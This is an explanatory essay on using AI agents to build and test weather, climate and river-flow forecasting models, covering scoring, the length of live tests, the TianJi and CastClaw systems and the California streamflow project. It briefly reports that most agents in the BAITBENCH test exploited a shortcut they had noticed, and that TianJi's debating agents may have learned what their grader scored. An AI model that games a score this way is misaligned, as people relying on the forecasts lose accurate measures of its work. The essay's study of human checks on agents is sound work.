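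The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) launched the AI Weather Quest in 2025. Each week, entrants submit global forecasts of temperature, air pressure and rainfall several weeks ahead. Nobody can predict a given afternoon's weather that far in advance, so the forecasts concern broader departures from normal. For each place and variable, past weather defines five ranges that are equally likely in an ordinary year. Entrants give a probability for each range, and the baseline gives each one 20%.

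The score is the ranked probability skill score (RPSS). To compute it, an evaluator adds up the probabilities from the lowest range to the highest and compares the running totals $F_k$ with those of the outcome, $O_k$, which jump from 0 to 1 at the range that occurred:

$$RPSS = 1 - \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{5}(F_k-O_k)^2}{\sum_{k=1}^{5}(B_k-O_k)^2}$$

Here $B_k$ are the running totals of the baseline. A perfect forecast scores 1, and one no better than the baseline scores 0.

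Suppose a forecast gives the five temperature ranges probabilities of 10%, 10%, 20%, 25% and 35%, from coldest to warmest. If the week is in the warmest range, the forecast's sum is 0.63 and the baseline's is 1.2, so the RPSS is 0.47. If the week is in the coldest range, the forecast's sum is 1.93 and the RPSS is −0.61. Because the score uses running totals, a forecast that favours a range next to the observed one is penalised less than one that favours the opposite extreme. To score a season, an evaluator would add up the sums for all forecasts before taking the ratio.

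An entry called MicroDuet won the first season, from September to November 2025. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026), by MicroDuet's developers, reports that it placed first for every variable and lead time. It beat the systems of 34 teams, three ECMWF AI models, and six government agencies' physics-based models, corrected for systematic errors. It also beat a combination of those six models.

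Winning every category of a live contest is impressive, but the season lasted only about 13 weeks. Slow changes in ocean temperature can affect weather for months, so conditions can favour one model for a whole autumn. The categories also aren't independent, because air pressure, temperature and rainfall in the same week are connected.

*AIFS-SUBS* (2026) uses a longer record from the same competition, from mid-August 2025 to mid-February 2026, to compare the AIFS-SUBS system with ECMWF's physics-based model and a Chinese AI model, FuXi-S2S. For FuXi-S2S, it uses the forecasts entered in the competition under the name Fengshun instead of rerunning the model, so nobody could have improved those forecasts with hindsight. A public archive of live forecasts thus lets researchers make new comparisons later while keeping this protection, although they can still choose a favourable period or scoring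 measure afterwards.

### The cost in time

Shin's agents made 661 attempts in three searches, and ERA scored 2,000 COVID-19 programs in about 40 hours of running time. A live influenza season provides only about 30 scores in seven months, and quarterly GDP provides them far more slowly. Under the assumptions of the invented example, confirming a 5% gain would take 155 quarters (39 years) if the quarters were independent, and about 116 years at a correlation of 0.5. Shin's 36-quarter holdout was retrospective largely because no researcher can wait that long.

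Daily targets are more practical. Under the same assumptions, a forecaster of electricity demand could collect the 465 days needed in about 15 months. But those days might include only one cold winter, and a model could fail in the next heatwave.

A system may also become outdated before a long test of it ends. Google, for example, changed ERA's method between one season and the next. If a developer freezes a model for 15 seasons, the result will describe a model that nobody would still choose to run. If the developer updates the model every few weeks, the final average will cover a sequence of models. That average can still be useful for measuring how well the developer's whole forecasting process works, including the updates, but it doesn't show that the latest model is better than the one it replaced.

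Developers can avoid some of the work of a live test, though not the wait. They can deposit a finished program in a public archive with a time stamp, save each week's data as first published, and run the program on the saved data a year later. The program can't have used the outcomes unless it calls an outside model that has been updated since. Developers can also test many frozen programs over the same year. But with 20 finalists, a simple correction for the number of tests raises the requirement for each from 155 independent weeks to 333, so an agent still has to narrow the hundreds of candidates from its overnight search to a few before the live test begins.

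A live test reveals large errors sooner than small improvements. If a retrospective test shows a 20% gain and the gain is real, one season of 30 correlated weeks has an 80% chance of confirming it. A model that relied on corrected data may lose its apparent lead during the first holiday reporting delays. A developer can therefore run a new model alongside the old one for a season, without letting anyone act on the new forecasts, and drop the new model if it does clearly worse. For a 2% gain, however, a live test would take longer than a person's career to give a reliable answer.

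## Agents as testers, and the decisions people still make

A live test can take years, so somebody has to decide which programs to test live and what to test beforehand. Agents can help with this testing as well as with building the models, but they are better suited to some parts than others. For a model that forecasts how much water a river will carry in spring, running a fixed test means computing the model's error on past springs, and anyone with the data can repeat the calculation. Diagnosing a failure means explaining, for example, why the forecasts are worst in the southern mountains. A shortage of snow sensors might be the cause, but confirming that takes another experiment. Somebody also has to decide what the test should be, including whether an error in the February forecast matters more than the same error in April. That depends on what reservoir managers do with each forecast,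 so it can't be determined from past data.

### Running experiments and explaining the results

TianJi is a group of agents that run experiments in WRF, a physics-based weather simulator. One agent plans the work, and others prepare the data, run the simulator and analyse the output. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe two experiments and four simpler tasks in *TianJi An autonomous AI meteorologist for discovering physical mechanisms in atmospheric science*. Testing an explanation in a simulator is much like diagnosing why a forecast failed, though TianJi doesn't build forecasting models.

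The agents handled the engineering well. The first experiment took about 55 minutes and 164 calls to models and tools, and the second took about 130 minutes and 180 calls. In each experiment, the agents fixed three kinds of error without help, including a mismatch in the number of vertical levels.

The interpretation of the results was weaker. The first experiment tested whether dry soil ahead of a squall line (a moving line of thunderstorms) strengthens the front of the cold air beneath it, making the line move faster and last longer. With dry soil, the simulated cold pool was 1.21 degrees cooler than its surroundings, compared with 1.52 degrees in the control run, and the line broke into fragments. Zhang and colleagues write that the results "strongly validate" the hypothesis. They argue that the front advanced more easily through the drier air, but the line's breakup is poor evidence that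 dry soil makes it last longer. In their conclusion, they describe the hypothesis as one of "cold pool weakening", almost the opposite of what they set out to test.

The second experiment tested a human hypothesis that a sea two degrees warmer would push Typhoon In-fa clearly to the north. In the simulation, the storm's track instead shifted south by up to 0.34 degrees, so TianJi rejected the hypothesis. That shift is about 38 km, but elsewhere the paper gives the deviation as roughly 280 km, the same figure it gives for the squall line's shift. Small changes in starting conditions can also move a simulated typhoon, so the agents would have needed several pairs of runs to show that the warmer sea caused a shift of 38 km.

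The four simpler tasks were to extract and plot features of a typhoon from simulation output. Zhang and colleagues list all four as successful. One result puts the typhoon's peak at midnight on 14 September 2018, but the wording of another task puts it at noon on 15 September. The developers judged the work themselves and report no success rate over repeated attempts.

TianJi can also propose hypotheses. Three agents debated the causes of sudden typhoon turns for six rounds, while a fourth scored their proposals. The scores rose, in one case from 33 to 38, and Zhang and colleagues take this as proof that the debate produced a high-quality consensus. But the agents had revised their proposals in response to the scores, so the rise may only show that they had learned what that fourth agent scored highly. Ding and colleagues cite an earlier chemistry agent, ChemCrow, whose developers found that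 GPT-4 could not reliably separate correct results from flawed ones when it graded its own work. Of the nine systems in Ding and colleagues' survey that ran a closed loop of experiments, only one had an externally validated check inside the loop, and that system predates language model agents.

A forecaster can often check a diagnosis more directly than TianJi's developers did. If a lack of snow sensors explains the errors in the south, adding sensor data should reduce errors more there than elsewhere. An agent can run that experiment, and a person can read the result without trusting the agent's explanation.

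The NOAA Global Systems Laboratory planned a study of this kind in 2025, using its workflow software, Zyra. Under the plan, an agent would plot forecasts from NOAA's short-range weather models next to radar observations and flag any pattern that suggested a fault, such as storms that form an hour too early. It would then check the suspected fault against observations and log every step so others could repeat the work. People would choose the weather events and variables, design the pipeline, and make sure the agent's hypotheses made sense.

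The plan contains no results, and the findings in it are examples of what Zyra might report. It was written for a conference that required AI systems to be the main authors, and its timetable runs to late September, past the submission deadline it gives of 5 September. The planned check is also weak, because an agent that compares enough maps of one storm with the radar will always find some discrepancy, which the same radar data will then confirm. To show that the model has a persistent fault, the agent would have to predict the discrepancy for storms it had not yet examined.

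### The California river-flow project

The best account of how people and agents divided the work on a forecasting model comes from California. About 60% of the water Californians consume originates in the Sierra Nevada, where winter snow melts into rivers in spring and summer. The state's Department of Water Resources forecasts this runoff in its Bulletin 120, using a separate regression for each watershed. The regressions rely on past relationships between snow and runoff, which are changing as the climate warms.

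In *Probabilistic Seasonal Streamflow Forecasting Across California's Sierra Nevada Watersheds with Agentic AI*, Lopez-Gomez, Brenner and Schneider (2026) set out to improve on the bulletin. Their model forecasts monthly river flow in 23 watersheds, one to six months ahead. The target is the full natural flow, an estimate of what each river would carry without dams or diversions.

They used two AI systems from Google. Antigravity, an agentic assistant, looked for data, reviewed earlier research and wrote first versions of several models. ERA then improved each model in a tree search of 500 programs. The researchers examined the results, discussed changes with the assistant and sent the revised models back to ERA. The work was divided as follows:

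| Step | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Task | – | Chose the target, watersheds, lead times and test years |
| Data | Suggested datasets and wrote code to download them | Checked that each dataset was suitable and would be available on the forecast date |
| Data loader | – | Designed it to keep out later information |
| Validation periods | Worked out three periods covering droughts and wet years | Asked for a scheme that covered different climates |
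| Score | – | Designed the formula |
| Model inputs | Built all the features from the raw data | Suggested directions for research |
| Models | Proposed, wrote and tuned them | Requested some types and discarded those that overfitted |

Checking the data required knowing when agencies publish it. On the first day of a month, the state has not yet released the previous month's river flow, so the model is not allowed to use it. The researchers also rejected snow maps that the assistant had suggested, because the maps only go back to 2003.

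In other cases, the score was enough. Indices of large-scale climate patterns lowered the error on the training data but raised it on the validation data. ERA removed them, and the researchers later ruled them out explicitly.

The assistant also took many of its best ideas from other people's work. The researchers told it to study the leading entries in the Water Supply Forecast Rodeo, a public competition for river forecasts in the western United States. Many of these entries used gradient boosting to predict quantiles, which worked much better than the neural networks the assistant had tried. The final model combines three gradient-boosting programs, with weights that depend on the month of the forecast. The assistant proposed the three-part design, and in ERA's tests the combination did better than any of its parts.

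### What the score would have let through

The score that ERA minimised has two equal parts, both based on the continuous ranked probability score. One part covers the monthly forecasts and gives half its weight to the one-third of forecast dates with the highest flows, so each of these dates counts about twice as much as each of the others. The other part covers total runoff from April to July, which Bulletin 120 also predicts, and weights the February, March and April forecasts at 25%, 35% and 40%.

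Dividing the result by the average flow gives one number for each of the three validation periods. With $\bar{\mathcal{L}}$ as the mean of these numbers and $\sigma$ as their standard deviation, ERA minimised

$$\mathcal{L}_{adj} = \bar{\mathcal{L}} + \frac{1}{2}\sigma$$

Suppose one model has an error of 20% of the average flow in every period, and another has errors of 10%, 15% and 32%. The second has a lower mean error, at 19%, but its standard deviation is 9.4 points, so its final score is 23.7%, worse than the first model's 20%. The scoring therefore penalizes models that do well only in certain climates.

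The formula has no such penalty for uneven performance across lead times. Some models that ERA optimised, including graph neural networks, did very well at certain lead times and overfitted at others, yet still had good overall validation scores. The researchers discarded them by hand. For example, suppose a simple model has an error of 20 at each of the six lead times, while a network has 12 at the first three and 26 at the last three. The network's average error is 19, so an unsupervised loop would keep it. But a reservoir manager who plans for summer in February relies on the longer lead times, where the network's error is 30% higher.

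Lopez-Gomez and colleagues don't report whether any of the discarded models had the best overall score, so an unsupervised search might have ended with the same final model. They also don't report how the discarded models did in the test years. Scoring them now would show whether the researchers' judgement had improved the forecasts. A developer could also turn that judgement into code by adding a penalty for differences between lead times, but only after somebody had noticed the problem.

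The researchers may have weakened the test when they chose how much each month's forecast counts toward the score. They gave April the most weight because their model's lead over Bulletin 120 is smallest in that month, but they show this only for 2021 to 2025, the years set aside for the final test. If they learned it from those years, the test results influenced the score that guided the search. They may instead have known it from earlier years, or expected it because the bulletin draws on more data by April. The three weights are also fairly similar, so any effect on the results is probably small. Still, withholding the test data from an agent doesn't prevent this kind of leak, because the people who design the score may have seen the data.

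### What five springs can show

The final comparison uses the average quantile loss at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. This is half the weighted interval score for a median and one 80% interval, so percentage gains are the same on either measure. Averaged over 2021 to 2025, the agent-built model's loss was 29% lower than Bulletin 120's for forecasts issued on 1 February and 11% lower for those issued on 1 March. The gap was smaller still by April.

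These figures cover only 15 of the 23 watersheds, because the state publishes just a median for the other eight. In February, the new model did better in all 15. Later in the season, the bulletin did better in the southern basins of the Kern, Kaweah and Kings rivers. Lopez-Gomez and colleagues suggest that their model benefits from the denser network of snow sensors farther north, and that the bulletin benefits from weather and hydrology forecasts their model doesn't use. They don't test either explanation. Adding those forecasts to the model would be an obvious experiment for an agent.

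The new model led in all 15 watersheds, but a wet or dry winter usually affects the whole mountain range, so the test is closer to five independent observations, one per year, than to 75. If each year were a coin toss between two equally good systems, the new model would come out ahead in all five years about 3% of the time and in at least four about 19%. The paper gives only the five-year average, so readers can't tell how many years the new model won.

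A single year could also account for much of the gain. In 2023, the April snowpack was the largest since 1952, and the new model's long-range forecasts were far too low. Large misses add more to the loss than small ones. For example, if 2023 made up 60% of the bulletin's total loss, the new model could gain about 30% by halving the loss in that year and matching the bulletin in the other four.

Data revisions may also have favoured the new model, as they did in ERA's COVID-19 test. The state issued its forecasts live, while the researchers ran their model later. They masked data that would not have arrived in time, but they don't mention using the data as they stood before later revisions. The river competition may have given the model another advantage, since the organisers or entrants may have picked the leading designs partly for their performance in some of the same years.

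The result is good evidence that people and agents together built a model that can compete with an established forecasting service, especially early in the season. The size of its lead is much less certain. Measuring that in a live test would take a long time, because each watershed gets only one new April–July forecast a year for each month in which forecasts are issued.

The project also saved less time than its most optimistic description suggests. Lopez-Gomez and colleagues write that the workflow compressed months of modelling into days. Columbia Climate School's *Event Recap* (2026), an account of a late-September meeting on AI agents in climate science, quotes Lopez-Gomez as saying the team developed the system in one to two months. Both statements could be true if the agents needed only days and people spent the rest of the time checking the data and revising the models. One to two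 months would still be fast, but the time people need for review limits how much time a faster agent can save.

### Asking for human feedback

The researchers in California stepped in whenever they saw a reason to. *CastClaw* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a system for forecasting time series, instead lets its agent choose at each step between using a permitted tool and asking a person for feedback. The agent then uses the checked results to decide whether to continue, repeat an analysis, switch to another candidate model or stop. The surrounding software validates candidates on past data and limits how long the agent can run.

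This design spares people from watching the whole search. But the agent has to recognise when it needs help, and a mistake it doesn't notice may never reach a person. Noticing a problem may not be enough either, since most of the agents that exploited a shortcut in BAITBENCH, the test of agents on artificial tables, had noticed it. A developer could therefore require human review in some cases, such as when the forecast error falls by an implausible amount or the agent wants to add a new data source.

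On five public datasets of electricity prices, CastClaw had the lowest squared and absolute errors compared with 16 baselines. This shows that the whole system can forecast well, but not how much the human feedback contributed. To measure that, a researcher would have to run the same agent on the same series with and without feedback. Both versions would need the same number of attempts, because a round of feedback also gives the agent another chance to improve its score.

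The reviewers in such an experiment should not know the outcomes. A reviewer who remembers that electricity prices jumped in a particular winter could unintentionally steer the agent towards a model that reacts quickly to jumps. The version with feedback would then do better because the reviewer leaked information about the outcomes. Using prices from after the experiment would avoid this.

### Questions without an automatic score

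In most forecasting projects, people decide what to test before the agent starts, so the results are weak evidence of how well an agent would make that decision itself. AI research provides better evidence. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. They then asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the agents' work as conference reviewers.

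One question was about the personas that language models can adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new data differ from the data a prediction model learned from. Neither was about forecasting, though epidemic forecasters also face the second problem when a new variant spreads.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 for language model calls, and additional computing credits. They did the engineering with almost no help, running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashing machines. The researchers fixed one software bug, extended the deadline by a day, and asked for a clearer rewrite. The original authors scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

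The agents were poor at judging what evidence would answer the question. They gave up their most ambitious ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other tried a handful of signals for detecting changed data, found that none worked and concluded that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

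An AI reviewer had raised the same objection, and neither agent's own reviewer ever recommended acceptance. The agents responded mostly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, although they needed a new approach. Both finished with more than half of their language model budget unspent, and both ignored written instructions, such as the limit on the paper's length. The agents received feedback in prose and had to work out that they should start again, whereas in an agent loop for forecasting, a failed idea gets a bad score and the agent tries another.

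However, Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. When an experiment contradicted an attractive claim, the agents usually dropped the claim, and in one case an agent traced a surprising reversal to an error in its own statistics. One reason may be that these agents, unlike those in BAITBENCH, had no automatic score to exploit.

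The study covered only two questions, too few to show how often agents would fail at open-ended research. The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own approach to each question. But a second run on one question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, failed in much the same way. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models.

They had also asked 12 collaborators, who study agents for a living, for predictions. The median estimate was a 30% chance that the original authors would recommend acceptance, even weakly. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, but the agents didn't.

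### What scientists who use agents expect

People already supervise agents less on some programming work. At the Columbia meeting, Stephan Hoyer of Periodic Labs described adding a feature to his team's atmospheric model, which had taken several person-years to write. He had estimated that the feature would take a doctoral student about three months. Claude did most of the work in a couple of hours, "with very minimal supervision".

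Hoyer expects agents to improve faster at some tasks than at others. He said that the most valuable training tasks for AI models have answers a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests, and that agents are much weaker where the metrics are "fuzzy". He finds it hard to imagine how a company could train a model on a research agenda that lasts several years. If he is right, agents should keep getting better at raising a forecast score, but improve more slowly at choosing which score to use.

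Translating a climate model's code is a good example of work with a reference answer, because researchers can compare the new program's output with the old one's. Many climate models are written in Fortran, an old programming language, and run on ordinary processors. Gavin Schmidt (2026), in *AI and climate modeling update*, a post on the climate science site RealClimate, calls translating such code a nearly perfect use for agents. He points to a recent preprint in which agents quickly translated a complete ocean model to run on graphics processors.

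Comparing outputs doesn't catch everything. Sameer Mohammed of Amazon Web Services told the Columbia meeting that a translated program may save information that the original never stored, which can create a security risk without a visible error. In his view, "the hard part is no longer writing the code" but defining what it should do.

Schmidt also reports that many AI models that imitate physics-based ones do well at short-term forecasts, the task their developers designed them for. But when researchers raised the ocean temperature everywhere by the same amount, the models' responses differed widely and were mostly unreliable. The models had learned that tomorrow's weather usually resembles today's, which helps little when the sea suddenly warms. An agent that had only the short-term score would have had no reason to test them with a warmer ocean.

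Long-range climate projections may have no such score. In *Experts* (Tandon, 2026), a collection of interviews for the website Carbon Brief, Doug McNeall of the Met Office says that developers can test weather models quickly because they have plenty of observations. Climate projections concern conditions outside the observational record. William Collins of the University of East Anglia says the field's central challenge is the lack of data about the future. An agent could still compare its model with a physics-based one, but any error in the physics-based model would then carry over to the agent's.

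Lopez-Gomez is more optimistic about checking. He told the Columbia meeting that agents can write tests as easily as they write programs, so scientists can no longer say that verification is too much work. He expects trust to grow because people will have more ways to check results, not because they will trust the agents themselves. Tests written by agents would reduce the routine checking that people do. But an agent can make the same mistake in the test as in the program. If it wrongly treats last month's river flow as available on the first of the month, it may write a data loader that includes the figure and a test that the loader passes. Someone who knows the publication schedule still has to check both.

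Work with fewer automatic checks has needed more supervision. The Star's *AI ‘scientists’ help human ones answer urgent climate questions* (2026) describes how more than a dozen scientists wrote a review of research on the Atlantic ocean circulation with Google's Gemini. They covered 79 papers in 46 person-hours, about ten times faster than usual. They kept almost everything the AI contributed, which made up 42% of the final text, but reported that "substantial oversight was required".

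People who have no expert to check their work can also use agents for faster analysis. Sarika de Bruyn, who manages data at the research centre that hosted the Columbia meeting, said that a resident had used the centre's agent to show that their neighbourhood would be prone to heatwaves. The resident then successfully campaigned for sprinkler caps on local fire hydrants. A mistake in that analysis would probably have done little harm, but people could use the same tool to make much more expensive decisions.

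Pierre Gentine, who directs the centre, worries about how future reviewers will gain experience. Scientists develop intuition by doing the work themselves, he said, and younger researchers may rely on agents from the start. In the California project, researchers relied partly on what they called "expert human judgment" to reject models with good overall scores. A junior researcher who has only seen the overall score may not know to check each lead time separately.
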